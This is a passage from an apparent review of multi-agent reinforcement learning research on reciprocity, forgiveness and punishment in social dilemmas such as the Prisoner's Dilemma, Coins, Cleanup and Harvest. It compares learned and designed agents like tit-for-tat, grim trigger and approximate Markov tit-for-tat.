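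If the partner's reward has weight w, cooperating changes what an agent receives by 4w − 2(1 − w), or 6w − 2. An agent with w above 1/3 therefore does best by cooperating whatever its partner does. Under Baker's sampling rules, w exceeds 1/3 in about three games out of eight, so each agent regularly meets both partners who are willing to cooperate and partners with a reason to defect.

In Baker's experiment, agents saw the weights that set how they shared rewards only through random noise, and one agent might have a much clearer view than the other. An agent that could not tell whether its partner was a friend or a rival had to judge by the partner's behaviour. Baker then tested the trained agents in the original game, with selfish rewards and no uncertainty. Agents trained from the start on selfish rewards always defected. Those trained with shared rewards cooperated with each other, and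 defected more against a constant defector than against a constant cooperator. Cooperation appeared sooner when there was more uncertainty in training.

The two agents had to have different information. When both saw the same noisy weights, they learned to defect. When their views were equally noisy but differed, they cooperated, but often kept cooperating with a partner that always defected. Reciprocity also became much more stable when each agent had a 10% chance of being replaced by an earlier version of the policy, presumably because agents kept meeting behaviour that the current population no longer showed.

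Baker cites a 1982 result by the economist David Kreps and colleagues that suggests another explanation for Weis and colleagues' experiment. Rational players in a Prisoner's Dilemma of known length should always defect, but they will often cooperate if each thinks the other might be playing tit-for-tat. Telling agents whom they face removes this doubt, so both this account and the extortion account predict that identified partners will defect. The staged training is better evidence for extortion because exploiters became cooperative during it, but it does not show that the same process produced the cooperation in the mixed pool.

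A grim agent would pass Baker's test for reciprocity. In one set of experiments, Baker counted a policy as reciprocal if, in a ten-round game, it defected at least one more time against a constant defector than against a constant cooperator. In the main experiments, Baker treated a larger difference as evidence of stronger reciprocity, although grim scores higher on this measure than win-stay, lose-shift does. Baker raises the concern that agents playing tit-for-tat might never recover from an error, but the test does not include any errors.

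### A partner that changes course

A co-player that defects for a while and then cooperates again would fill this gap, but the length of its defection matters. Suppose an agent and a scripted partner have both been cooperating. The partner defects for one or two rounds, then cooperates whatever the agent does. The table shows the agent's moves in the four rounds after the first defection.

| Agent's strategy | Partner defects once | Partner defects twice |
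|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperation | C C C C | C C C C |
| Tit-for-tat | D C C C | D D C C |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | D D D D | D C C C |
| Grim trigger | D D D D | D D D D |

After a single defection, win-stay, lose-shift looks exactly like grim. It defects in response, earns the highest payoff because the partner is cooperating again, and so keeps defecting until the script ends. If the partner defects twice in a row, both players get a bad payoff in the second round and the agent returns to cooperation. An experimenter who tested runs of defections of only one length could therefore mistake a forgiving strategy for a grim one. All-or-None also looks like grim after two defections and needs three before it returns to cooperation.

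A scripted partner shows how a trained agent treats someone who has resumed cooperating. Forcing a deviation in a game between two copies of the agent shows whether they can restore cooperation together, as two win-stay, lose-shift players do after a single slip. A good set of unfamiliar partners would also include a grim player, a player that turns grim only after a second defection, and tit-for-tat. An agent that defects now and then will do much worse with the grim player than with tit-for-tat.

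It would be especially informative to test Weis and colleagues' agents with a scripted partner that switches from defection to cooperation in round 50. The random strategies in their pool never change during a game, so an agent that judges such a partner in the first 20 rounds loses little by ignoring later evidence. This habit could make it slow to forgive. The learning partners do change, which encourages the agent to keep responding to new evidence. The test would show which influence was stronger.

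### Reputation among three agents

Baker also trained groups of three in which two agents at a time played while all three watched. In one test, one agent sat out until the last round and then met a partner that had either always cooperated or always defected against the third agent. It defected far more often against the defector, although the two had never played each other. Agents trained with selfish rewards, or with shared rewards but no uncertainty, did not learn to do this.

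In a harder test that comes closer to forgiveness, the agent first played a few rounds with another trained agent, then watched that agent face a constant defector, and finally played both of them. Ideally it would cooperate with its earlier partner and defect against the constant defector. But a partner that reciprocates will have defected against the constant defector while the agent watched. To keep cooperating with that partner, the agent has to excuse the defection as justified or give more weight to the earlier cooperation. In some runs the agent cooperated with its earlier partner up to 60% more than with the defector, but only when training had included many old versions of the policy.

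The excused defection was against another player, so the test still provides little evidence about how agents treat a partner that has defected against them. It would measure forgiveness if the earlier partner were made to defect once against the agent itself.

In Cleanup and Harvest, agents trained with randomly shared rewards collected about as much in total as agents in earlier studies, and far more than agents trained on selfish rewards. Uncertainty made no difference in these games, although it had produced reciprocity in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the agents may have learned to clean and to limit their harvesting regardless of what others did. Baker reports only the group's total reward for these two games, which doesn't show whether agents responded to each other's behavior.

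In another of Baker's games, exclusion could easily be mistaken for a grudge. Three simulated creatures compete for food that can support only two of them, and they can attack each other. A creature that dies returns after 100 steps. With enough uncertainty in training, up to 90% of the deaths in a game were of the same creature, because the other two had teamed up against it. They kept it out because food was scarce and a stable pair had no reason to let a third back in, not because of anything it had done.

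### Choosing partners instead of punishing them

In larger populations, agents can respond to a defector by avoiding it. *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019) gave neural Q-learners this option. In every round, each agent saw everyone's last move, picked a partner and played the Prisoner's Dilemma with it once. The chosen agent could not refuse. When the experimenters paired agents at random instead, all the agents learned to defect.

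Partner choice led to cooperation in four phases. At first the agents chose partners badly and learned to defect. By about episode 2,500 they had learned to find cooperators, mainly to exploit them. From about episode 5,000, more agents learned to retaliate, which made exploitation less rewarding. After about 15,000 episodes most interactions were cooperative and tit-for-tat was the most common strategy. The population never reached this cooperative phase if agents explored too little, and if they explored too much it got there sooner but cooperated less.

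Since these agents saw only a partner's last move, they could learn just four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and its reverse. They could not learn grim. The design also makes forgiveness automatic, because one cooperative move hides any earlier defection. An agent that has just defected can choose a tit-for-tat partner and cooperate. It earns 0 in that round instead of 1, because the partner defects, but from the next round everyone treats it as a cooperator. The experiment therefore shows that partner choice can support retaliation, but the return to cooperation afterwards results from what the agents could see.

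In this design, other agents avoid an agent that has just punished a defector, because its last move was a defection. Unconditional cooperators don't have this problem, and they earned the most during the third phase because other agents' willingness to punish protected them. Son and colleagues found that showing agents a longer record did not solve the problem and slowed the spread of cooperation. Defectors could then pick out the unconditional cooperators, whose records contain almost no defections, and avoid the retaliators.

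Agents will rarely know what everyone else last did. In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, Leung, Turrini and colleagues (2026) let agents remember only the last move that each of the others had played against them. Mutual cooperation stayed below 20% when only the agent choosing a partner learned from the choice, and was a little above 40% when the chosen agent learned from it too. Having one randomly selected agent watch each game raised mutual cooperation above 90% in populations of 30. In populations of 50, it reached about 85% with one observer and above 90% with two.

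Limited information can make a forgiving strategy act like a grim one. If an agent playing tit-for-tat avoids a partner after a defection, and the partner later starts to cooperate with others, the agent finds out only if the partner seeks it out or the agent happens to watch the partner play. Observers shorten this avoidance by passing on information about how the partner now behaves. In Leung and colleagues' experiments, agents with observers chose 4.26 different partners per episode on average, compared with 1.5 for agents that relied on their own experience. The researchers did not follow individual agents after a defection, so the results don't show how long a reformed defector has to wait before others choose it again.

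### Leaving after a defection

Agents can also start with a random partner and decide after each round whether to stay. *Defection at First Sight* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) studied 20 Q-learners that knew nothing about a new partner. The agents learned one rule for the first round with a partner and another for all later rounds. Nearly all came to defect in the first round and stay with their partner anyway. In later rounds, most either always cooperated or played tit-for-tat, and many left any partner that defected. After five million episodes, about 75% of interactions were mutually cooperative. When agents could also learn a separate rule for the second round, about 60% were mutually cooperative after ten million episodes.

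The researchers describe the agents as forgiving the initial defection. The unconditional cooperators make this possible because they offer cooperation at once, whereas two tit-for-tat players that both defected in the first round keep defecting until one of them cooperates by chance. But this forgiveness is for an opening defection that everybody commits. When an established partner defects, the agents usually leave.

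Leaving a partner after one defection is grim because it ends the relationship, but lenient because the defector moves on to a partner that knows nothing of its past. The defector's punishment is that it can expect the new partner to defect, and then has to build up cooperation again. The agent that leaves faces the same prospect, which may be why many agents stayed with partners that had defected.

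Leaving can even replace reciprocity altogether. In *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) analyse agents that each cooperate with a fixed probability, whatever a partner has done, and adjust this probability by learning. Pairs stay together only after mutual cooperation. In a game of two rounds, learning raises cooperation if

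b × (variance of the cooperation probabilities in the population) > 2c.

Cooperating in the first round costs c, but it lets the agent keep a partner that has cooperated, and such partners are on average more cooperative than new ones. The advantage is the benefit b times the variance in the agents' probability of cooperating. If all agents are alike, a new partner is as good as the old one and nobody gains by cooperating. Cooperating in the second round costs another c and gains nothing, because the game then ends. The variance of a probability is at most 1/4, so b has to exceed 8c for the advantage to outweigh both costs, although the paper gives the limit as 4c. Longer games need a smaller benefit because an agent can keep a good partner for more rounds.

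The opposite rule, which keeps pairs together only after mutual defection, works equally well in the two-round game. An agent that cooperates with a defector then draws a new partner. Under either rule, defecting leads to worse partners without anyone retaliating. Such a population can sustain some cooperation although none of its members would pass Baker's test, let alone a test for forgiveness.

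The pairing rule in that analysis is fixed, but agents can also learn whom to pair with. Fan et al., in *Co-Learning of Strategy and Structure Achieves Full Cooperation in Complex Networks*, trained agents that learned both whether to cooperate with each neighbour and whether to form or cut ties. These agents could reach full cooperation, and the outcome depended on how quickly they updated their ties relative to their strategies.

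## Agents designed to reciprocate in Coins, Cleanup and Harvest

When agents learn reciprocity, experimenters seldom find out how forgiving it is. Some researchers have instead written the rule for punishing and forgiving into the agents, which use reinforcement learning only to learn skills such as fetching a coin or cleaning a river. In Coins, a forgiving agent built this way kept nearly all the gains from cooperation when it played against a copy of itself, while a grim agent kept none. However, the two agents also detected defection differently, which probably explains much of the gap.

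### Approximate Markov tit-for-tat

In 2017, Lerer and Peysakhovich designed approximate Markov tit-for-tat, the agent with a threshold and a punishment of k steps. It uses two policies learned through self-play: a selfish policy from a training run in which each player receives only its own reward, and a cooperative policy from a run in which each receives the sum of both rewards. The agent then stops learning and plays a single game against an unknown co-player, switching between the two policies.

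While it cooperates, the agent compares each of the co-player's moves with the move its cooperative policy would have made in the co-player's place. If they match, it records nothing. If they differ, it simulates the game many times from that point. Half of the simulations begin with the co-player's actual move and half with the recommended one, and both players cooperate from then on. The difference in the co-player's average reward estimates what it gained by deviating, and the agent adds this to a running total. Once the total passes the threshold, the agent uses more simulations to find a k for which

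(co-player's reward if cooperation continues) − (its reward if both defect for k steps and then cooperate) > α × total gain.

The designer chooses α, which must be above 1. After the punishment, the total starts again from zero.

In the version of Coins that Eccles and colleagues used, a cooperative pair can earn about 50 points in 500 steps, or 0.05 points per player per step. A pair that grabs every coin earns roughly nothing. If the co-player gains 1 point by taking a coin of the agent's colour, and this is enough to pass the threshold, the agent punishes it. With α = 2, the co-player has to lose more than 2 points, so the punishment lasts 41 steps. If the threshold is 1.5, the agent ignores the first theft and punishes the second for 81 steps. The agent loses as many points per step of punishment as the co-player does, because Coins has no sanction that hurts only the offender.

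If there is no noise and cooperation is valuable enough compared with the largest gain from one deviation, a co-player does best by cooperating whenever the agent does. A constant defector still gains a little each time the agent resumes cooperation. To prevent this, Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest raising α with every punishment. Against a constant defector, such an agent would behave more and more like grim trigger.

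### The test against grim

The researchers compared four agents in Coins, with 1,000 games for each pairing. The table gives the average score of the agent named on the left.

| | Against a cooperator | Against a defector | Against the forgiving agent | Against the grim agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 68 | −56 | 65 | −56 |
| **Always defect** | 109 | 2 | 32 | 3 |
| **Forgiving agent** | 69 | −14 | 63 | −14 |
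| **Grim agent** | 109 | 2 | 33 | 2 |

When paired with their own type, forgiving agents earned 63 points each, close to the 68 earned by unconditional cooperators, while grim agents earned 2. A co-player facing the forgiving agent earned 65 by cooperating and 32 by defecting. Against the grim agent, a co-player earned −56 by cooperating and 3 by defecting, so the threat of permanent punishment gave it no reason to cooperate. The grim agent earned 109 points against an unconditional cooperator, as many as the constant defector did.

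The grim agent punished any move that differed from the one its own policy would choose. This rule was too strict for Coins, where a player can reach a coin two squares up and one across by three equally short routes. If a cooperator took a different route from the policy's, the agent treated it as a defector and punished it for the rest of the game. Even if two cooperative policies chose the same move 95% of the time, the chance of no mismatch in 50 steps would be only 8%. The forgiving agent simulates both routes, finds that they earn about the same, and adds almost nothing to its total.

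The gap between 63 and 2 could therefore come from the method of detecting defection, the length of the punishment, or both. A cleaner test would give the grim agent the same simulations and threshold and change only k, but the tournament did not include such an agent.

The scores offer some indirect evidence about forgiveness. An unconditional cooperator earned 68 points with another cooperator but 65 with the forgiving agent, which probably punished it occasionally by mistake. The cooperator lost only about 3 points because each punishment ended. If one mistake halfway through the game had led to permanent punishment, it would have lost about 62.

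The same four agents also played a version of the video game Pong in which a player who scores gains 1 point and the other player loses 2. The pair does best by hitting the ball back and forth without scoring. Two cooperators averaged −1 point each, two forgiving agents −2, and two grim agents −7, the same as two selfish ones. Exact moves don't reliably show intentions here either, because a player can return the ball while moving the paddle slightly earlier or later.

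### Teaching a selfish learner

Lerer and Peysakhovich then used the forgiving agent as a fixed teacher in Coins and trained a new, selfish learner against it. The learner learned to cooperate, and both players earned more points than a selfish teacher and its learner did. Learners trained with an unconditional cooperator learned to exploit it. Those trained with a selfish teacher also learned to grab every coin, though more slowly, because the teacher reached most coins first.

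The researchers did not try a grim teacher, but it would probably have failed. A beginner moves almost at random, so it would trigger permanent punishment within the first few steps of each game and rarely receive the rewards of cooperation. A teacher that returns to cooperation gives the learner repeated chances to compare those rewards with punishment. The experiment did not extend to Pong, where deterrence required a learner that gave more weight to future rewards than the training algorithm could reliably handle.

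### Judging a co-player by results

Approximate Markov tit-for-tat has to see every move and simulate its consequences. Later in 2017, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, proposed an agent that looks only at its own rewards. It cooperates while its average reward so far is above

(1 − α) × (average when both cooperate) + α × (average when it cooperates and the co-player defects)

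and otherwise plays a selfish policy. Here α lies between 0 and 1 and sets the agent's leniency.

How forgiving this rule is depends on the agents' shared history. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1, the threshold is 2.7 points a round when α = 0.1. Suppose two such agents cooperate until one defects by accident.

| Round of the slip | What the pair does next |
|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | One retaliation, then mutual defection forever |
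| 6 to 10 | One retaliation, then cooperation |
| 11 or later | Continues to cooperate |

After an early slip and the retaliation, both agents' average rewards are below 2.7. Both then defect and earn 1 point a round, which is too little to bring their averages back to 2.7. Later in the game, the same loss lowers the averages less because the agents have a longer record of good rewards. The rule is therefore grim at the start of the game, forgiving a little later and lenient after that.

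A co-player can win back the agent's cooperation by letting the agent earn extra reward, which Peysakhovich and Lerer call "giving flowers to apologize". For example, a co-player that cooperates for 50 rounds and then defects for 50 has to cooperate for another 59 rounds, earning nothing, before the agent's average passes 2.7 again. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat would return to cooperation without this compensation.

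Judging a partner by results is useful when agents cannot see each other. In Fishery, two agents fish on opposite sides of a lake. Young fish, worth 1 point each, appear on one side and mature as they swim to the other, where they are worth 3. Each agent should let young fish cross, but neither can see what the other catches. The outcome-based agents cooperated with cooperators and with each other, and soon stopped defectors from fully exploiting them.

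Rewards are a less reliable signal when they depend heavily on luck. To show this, the researchers made a risky version of Pong in which a player who concedes a point loses 20 points with a probability of one in ten and otherwise loses nothing, so the average loss is still 2. The middle column of scores shows how much worse each agent did against a defector than another defector would have done.

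| Game and agent | Score with a copy of itself | Loss to a defector | Co-player's advantage from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, outcome-based agent | 0 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| Pong, approximate Markov tit-for-tat | −1.6 | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| Risky Pong, outcome-based agent | −0.2 | 12.2 | −5.7 |
| Risky Pong, approximate Markov tit-for-tat | −3.6 | 3.1 | 2.5 |

In ordinary Pong, the simpler agent did at least as well. In 1,000-step games of the risky version, it often had too little evidence to recognise a defector, and co-players earned more by defecting against it. Its leniency hurt it against players who weren't cooperators but helped it with those who were, so it still had the better score when playing a copy of itself.

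### Matching a co-player's recent conduct

Switching between two policies makes sense when cooperation and defection are clearly distinct, but an agent in Cleanup can clean a lot, a little or not at all. In 2019, Eccles and colleagues designed agents that match whatever level of cooperation they meet. Their experiments combined one ordinary selfish learner, which they called the innovator, with one or more imitators. An imitator receives the game's reward plus a bonus that is highest when its own "niceness" equals the innovator's:

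bonus = −(imitator's niceness − innovator's niceness)²

The researchers defined niceness in two ways. One was a hand-written measure for each game, such as how much waste an agent had removed in Cleanup. The other was a neural network that learned to estimate how much each of the innovator's actions raised or lowered the imitator's future reward. In Coins, this network gave an average score of −0.35 to taking the imitator's coins and almost exactly zero to everything else.

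Niceness is a running total that shrinks by a factor of γ at each step, so a past action loses half its weight after ln 0.5 / ln γ steps. This half-life is about 69 steps at γ = 0.99. Eccles and colleagues used γ = 0.95 in all their runs, which gives a half-life of about 13.5 steps.

The half-life also limits how long an imitator has a reason to retaliate. Suppose the innovator takes one of the imitator's coins in Coins, which lowers the innovator's hand-written niceness score to −1. If the imitator immediately takes a coin in return, the two scores match and decay together. After one half-life, the innovator's score has recovered to −0.5. Retaliating then would put the imitator at −1, which is as far from −0.5 as the score of 0 it would have if it did nothing. After that point, the bonus favours not retaliating.

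A higher γ also makes repeated offences count for more. If the innovator takes a coin every 20 steps, its score falls as low as −1.6 at γ = 0.95 and −5.5 at γ = 0.99. These scores quantify the trade-off between provocability and forgiveness.

In Coins, both kinds of imitator led the innovator to take fewer of the wrong coins, and the pair earned more than two selfish learners. Neither kind matched the nearly perfect cooperation of approximate Markov tit-for-tat. Eccles and colleagues think that algorithm's abrupt switches between two policies gave learners a clearer signal than gradual matching did.

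The larger games had one innovator and four imitators. In Cleanup, the innovator learned to clean from time to time, several imitators followed, and the group earned far more than five selfish learners. In Harvest, the researchers measured how far into the game the average apple was picked. Perfectly even picking would score 0.5, but selfish learners scored 0.1 because they stripped the apples early. Groups with imitators collapsed the same way during training, then recovered, faster when the imitators used the hand-written measure than when they used the learned one. Even after training, these groups came fairly close to exhausting the apples.

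The researchers removed parts of the learned version in Cleanup to see which mattered. Besides the bonus, this version included a penalty for acting very differently from the innovator, because the network's estimates were unreliable for moves the innovator rarely made. With only the penalty, which led agents to copy the innovator's general habits but not to respond to what it did during the game, the group did no better than selfish learners. With only the bonus, the group cooperated in some runs but not in others.

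Imitators clearly responded to the innovator when they used the hand-written measure of niceness. The researchers trained another network to predict every agent's moves and used it to estimate how strongly each agent influenced the others. The innovator's influence on the imitators was 0.97 with the hand-written measure but only 0.35 with the learned one, compared with 0.27 between selfish learners. Every run used a γ of 0.95, so these results don't show how much cooperation depended on the speed of forgiving.

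### Debts that retaliation pays off

Imitators forget an offence over time, but an agent can also treat an offence as cancelled once it has retaliated. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, built learners called Reciprocators that keep a balance with each co-player. To update the balance, a Reciprocator adds the co-player's effect on its own expected reward and subtracts its effect on the co-player's expected reward. At each step, it receives a bonus equal to the balance multiplied by the effect of its current action on the co-player.

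If a co-player makes the Reciprocator lose 2 points, the balance is −2. An action that makes the co-player lose 1 point then earns a bonus of 2, the product of −2 and −1, and moves the balance to −1. A second such action brings the balance to zero, and further harm earns no bonus. Zhou and colleagues made retaliation reduce the balance because a tally of only the co-player's actions could keep rewarding punishment forever. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat makes an offender lose more than it gained, whereas a Reciprocator's bonus runs out once the harm it has done equals the harm it suffered.

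The Reciprocators and their co-players were all still learning while they played. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gives −1 and mutual defection −2, two ordinary learners averaged −1.98. When an ordinary learner faced a Reciprocator, the learner averaged −1.06 and the Reciprocator −1.03. In Coins, pairs of Reciprocators earned about 8 points per 32 steps, compared with about 2 for a version of LOLA that must estimate its partner's policy.

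Cooperation with an ordinary learner fluctuated somewhat. A Reciprocator compares each of its co-player's actions with what it expected, so a co-player that cooperates predictably soon stops earning credit. The Reciprocator then drifted towards exploiting its co-player, the co-player defected more, and the renewed bonus brought cooperation back. By the same logic, a predictable defector would stop adding to its debt, so the Reciprocator would have less and less reason to punish it.

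Fines allow a more precise response than withdrawing cooperation. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026), each agent uses a fixed formula to fine co-players for moves that a trained network rates as harmful to that agent, with larger fines for more harmful moves. The fines end as soon as the co-player stops defecting. If fines fail to reduce a co-player's defections, the agent fines it less often. This saves the agent money but is closer to giving up than to forgiving, because the co-player has not changed its behaviour.

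In Coins the maximum fine was 1.1 points, slightly more than a coin is worth, and agents learned to leave each other's coins alone. The pair's total reward was 24.63 with the full design and 24.62 when Tang and colleagues switched off the adjustment for failed fines. That total excludes the fines and the points punishers lost by imposing them, so it could not reflect any reduction in these losses from fining less. Removing the network that detects defection cut the total to 0.01. As in the grim comparison, punishment helped only if the agents could recognise defection correctly.

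### Cooperation in a ring of four

With more than two players, an agent may depend on another that it cannot repay. Le Gléau, Lemlouma and colleagues (2022), in *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning*, studied four agents that collect coins in separate rooms. When an agent picks up a coin, the agent whose colour matches the coin gains 2 points, and the collector loses 1 point if the coin is not its own. In the circular version, A's room holds only B's coins, B's room holds only C's, C's room holds only D's and D's room holds only A's. All four agents gain if they all collect, but B cannot repay A because B's room has none of A's coins.

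In the circular game, ordinary tit-for-tat breaks down because each agent waits for help from the one it is helping. A graph-based version keeps a map of who can help whom and who is currently helping. It looks for closed loops of help and adjusts how much it gives based on how much comes back around the loop. Groups of these agents earned 65.3 points per 100 steps in this game, compared with 5.8 for ordinary tit-for-tat and 67.8 for unconditional cooperators. When the agents could help each other in pairs, the two kinds of tit-for-tat did about equally well.

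A ring also makes forgiveness more important. If every agent passed on the treatment it had received, a single lapse by D would lead A to stop helping B, then B to stop helping C, and then C to stop helping D. The lapse would keep circling, like the echo between two tit-for-tat players, and each agent would punish someone who had done nothing wrong.

Le Gléau and colleagues tested a remedy in which agents occasionally offer more cooperation at random, similar to generous tit-for-tat. They report that this raises rewards without making the agents easier to exploit, but the evidence is weak. Total reward rose from 61.3 to 64.9 in the circular game and from 62.7 to 62.8 in the paired one, with only three runs of each and margins of error of about 3 points.

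In these tests, the experimenters told the agents who was cooperating with whom. When agents had to work this out from each other's moves, the group still earned 57.9 points in the circular game, but defectors could exploit its members almost as easily as they could exploit unconditional cooperators, and co-players earned more by defecting than by cooperating. The method also requires much more computation as groups grow, because each agent needs a separate policy for every combination of players it might help, which means 16 policies per agent in a four-player game.

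### Reciprocal Q-Augmentation

The most recent design, from October 2026, removes the need to know the co-player's rewards. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026), an agent learns to predict how its co-player will respond to each of its moves. It then estimates how a move affects the co-player by swapping the two roles and calculating what it would expect to earn in the co-player's position. It learns a cooperative policy by adding this estimate to its own expected reward, and a hostile one by subtracting it. Swapping roles works only if both players have the same actions and the game has the same logic for each, although their payoffs can differ.

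The agent uses a running sum to decide when to switch between the two policies. At each step, it takes the value it would expect if the co-player followed the agent's own cooperative policy, subtracts the value to itself of the co-player's actual move, and adds the result to the sum, which can never fall below zero. When the sum passes a threshold, the agent plays the hostile policy for K steps, then resets the sum and cooperates again.

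In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs, if only immediate rewards count and the agent's cooperative policy cooperates 95% of the time, the agent expects 2.85 points from a co-player that behaves likewise. Each defection by the co-player adds 2.85 to the sum, and each cooperative move subtracts 0.15. With a threshold of 5, the agent tolerates one defection but punishes a second if no more than four cooperative moves separate them. Nineteen cooperative moves cancel the first defection completely.

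Since the sum stops at zero, good behaviour can cancel earlier offences but cannot earn credit for later ones. Peysakhovich and Lerer's outcome-based agent does allow such credit, and with a threshold of 2.7 it would tolerate 5 rounds of exploitation after 50 cooperative rounds and 55 after 500. The new agent's tolerance stays the same no matter how long the co-player has cooperated. But its punishment has a fixed length, so an offence that just passes the threshold brings the same K steps of punishment as a larger one.

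Morri and colleagues tested the agent against a learner using PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two PPO learners defected and earned 2 points a round between them. An agent that used only its cooperative policy earned 0.7 against a PPO learner, which earned 3.7. When the agent switched between its policies, the pair's total rose to 5.99 out of a possible 6. The total reached this level whether the agent had trained beforehand or learned both policies during the experiment.

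The advantage of switching disappeared in CleanUp-lite, the two-player game that Meulemans and colleagues introduced. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Pair | Total reward | Waste cleaned by the PPO learner | Apples the PPO learner collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two PPO learners | 14 ± 5 | 160 ± 40 | 40 ± 40 |
| Cooperative agent and PPO learner | 18 ± 5 | 160 ± 90 | 100 ± 60 |
| Switching agent and PPO learner | 16 ± 2 | 189 ± 22 | 80 ± 29 |

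On average, the PPO learner cleaned most when its partner could punish it, but the pair earned most when the partner always cooperated. The ranges overlap so much that neither difference is certain. The switching agent tried to zap its partner about 60,000 times during training, roughly twice as often as the purely cooperative agent did. A zap stops the target from acting for five rounds, so punishing a partner for not cleaning also prevents it from cleaning.

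Morri and colleagues conclude that reciprocity helps less when the main difficulty is dividing up the work. A pair in CleanUp-lite may earn most if one agent cleans while the other picks apples, and an agent that expects its partner to act as it would could mistake this division of labour for defection. The length of the punishment, K, may also have been wrong for this game. The design makes it easy to vary K from a single step to the rest of the game, which would show how much forgiveness contributes.

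### What the co-players learned

A designer made each of these agents forgiving by choosing the length of the punishment, the speed of forgetting or the rule for settling debts. Experiments with these agents can show how a forgiving agent affects its partners, but not whether selfish learners would become forgiving without help. The same researchers found some evidence that selfish learners often do not.

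Lerer and Peysakhovich trained pairs of selfish policy-gradient learners in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma under favourable conditions. The learners remembered the previous round, each game began as if both had just cooperated, and each round had only a 5% chance of being the last. They could have learned tit-for-tat, grim trigger or win-stay, lose-shift, but they cooperated reliably only when the payoffs were changed to make cooperating the better move even in a single round. Tabular Q-learners have done better under some settings, but this result explains why the researchers built reciprocity into their agents.

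Partners of these designed agents learn to cooperate without necessarily learning to reciprocate. The best response to such an agent, as to tit-for-tat, is to cooperate, so the partner never needs to learn to punish defection. In Cleanup, Eccles and colleagues took an innovator that had learned to clean alongside four imitators and continued training several copies of it together without any imitators. The copies soon cleaned less and the group's reward fell, because the imitators had been enforcing cooperation and the innovator had never learned to do so.

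## Punishment learned in Cleanup and Harvest

In the usual versions of Cleanup and Harvest, every agent has a beam that it could use to enforce cooperation, but it has to learn how to use it. Selfish agents mostly learn either not to fire the beam or to use it to drive rivals away from the apples. To get agents to aim at offenders, designers have so far had to add an extra motive, such as envy, a bounty or a built-in penalty rule. That motive largely determines when the punishment stops.

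### Time-outs that keep rivals out

Perolat and colleagues trained twelve selfish Q-learners in the original Harvest game, where a hit from the beam removes an agent for 25 steps. For about 900 episodes the agents found no use for the beam and fired it less and less. Meanwhile they got so good at finding apples that between roughly episodes 900 and 1,500 they stripped the map about halfway through each game. At the worst point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably, so the collapse came from competition.

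Then the agents began to hit each other with the time-out beam. When few apples were left, an agent that removed a rival could take the apples the rival would have eaten. With more training, agents fired even when apples were plentiful. The total harvest recovered to slightly above its original level, because at any moment some agents were in time-out and the others could eat without exhausting the apples. When the experimenters disabled the beam, the agents harvested much less sustainably.

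Removing an agent leaves more apples on the map, whether that agent was greedy or careful. An observer could easily mistake this effect for successful punishment of greed.

In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could fire. It settled in a small part of the map, kept the others out and harvested there sustainably, while they depleted most of the rest of the map. It collected more apples than they did. On maps with walled regions, the first agent that learned to guard an entrance could keep most of the apples for a long time.

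This kind of exclusion can last even though each time-out is short. Keeping one rival out for a whole game of 1,000 steps takes about 40 hits. The guard gains from every hit on an agent near its apples, whatever that agent has done before, so an intruder cannot regain access by harvesting carefully.

Removing a co-player can raise a pair's total harvest. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) reports measured payoffs for a two-agent Harvest in which defecting means stunning the co-player and taking every apple. Two cooperators earned about 0.3 points each per step, and two defectors about 0.06 each. A lone defector earned 0.9 and its co-player −0.01, for a total of 0.89, compared with about 0.6 for two cooperators. These payoffs violate Leibo and colleagues' condition that 2R exceed T + S, so agents would earn more by taking turns stunning each other than by both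 showing restraint. Because firing the beam is part of defecting in this version, a count of hits would be a poor measure of punishment.

### Why selfish agents rarely punish

A time-out temporarily removes the target, which leaves more apples for the shooter. But a fine doesn't remove the target, and the shooter loses a point, so a selfish agent gains from fining only if the target later treats that agent better.

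Tang and colleagues gave several existing learning algorithms a punishing action in Coins. Ordinary independent actor–critic agents never learned to use it effectively and kept taking each other's coins. Agents with a separate punishment network did the same, even though the researchers trained that network to maximise the pair's total reward.

The main obstacle is probably timing. An owner loses 2 points when a coin is stolen, and the punisher in these experiments lost 1.1 points for a full fine, so a fine that prevents one theft leaves the punisher better off. But a thief that has not yet learned to respond to fines will keep stealing for the rest of the game. It changes only after many games with regular fines, and the victim learns that fining loses points, and stops, long before then. Early fines also come mostly from random exploration, so they hit cooperators as often as thieves and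 teach neither anything.

### Envy, guilt and the fifty-point fine

Hughes and colleagues got around this obstacle by making agents dislike unequal rewards. They adapted a formula from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. In a group of N agents, agent i learns from

uᵢ = rᵢ − [α/(N − 1)] Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − [β/(N − 1)] Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

Here rᵢ is the agent's reward at this step, and the sums run over the other agents j. Each e is a running total of one agent's rewards, reduced by a fixed factor at every step, and every agent can see all the totals. The weight α sets the penalty for being behind others, which the researchers compare to envy, and β sets the penalty for being ahead, which they compare to guilt. They got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

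The two motives helped in different games.

| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| **Guilt** | Large improvement, if most of the group has it | Small improvement |
| **Envy** | No improvement | Large improvement, even with one such agent in five |

In Cleanup, a guilty agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty by cleaning, which grows apples for the others. In groups of five guilty agents, two cleaned steadily and nobody needed to punish. But selfish agents can easily exploit guilty ones, so one or two guilty agents are not enough.

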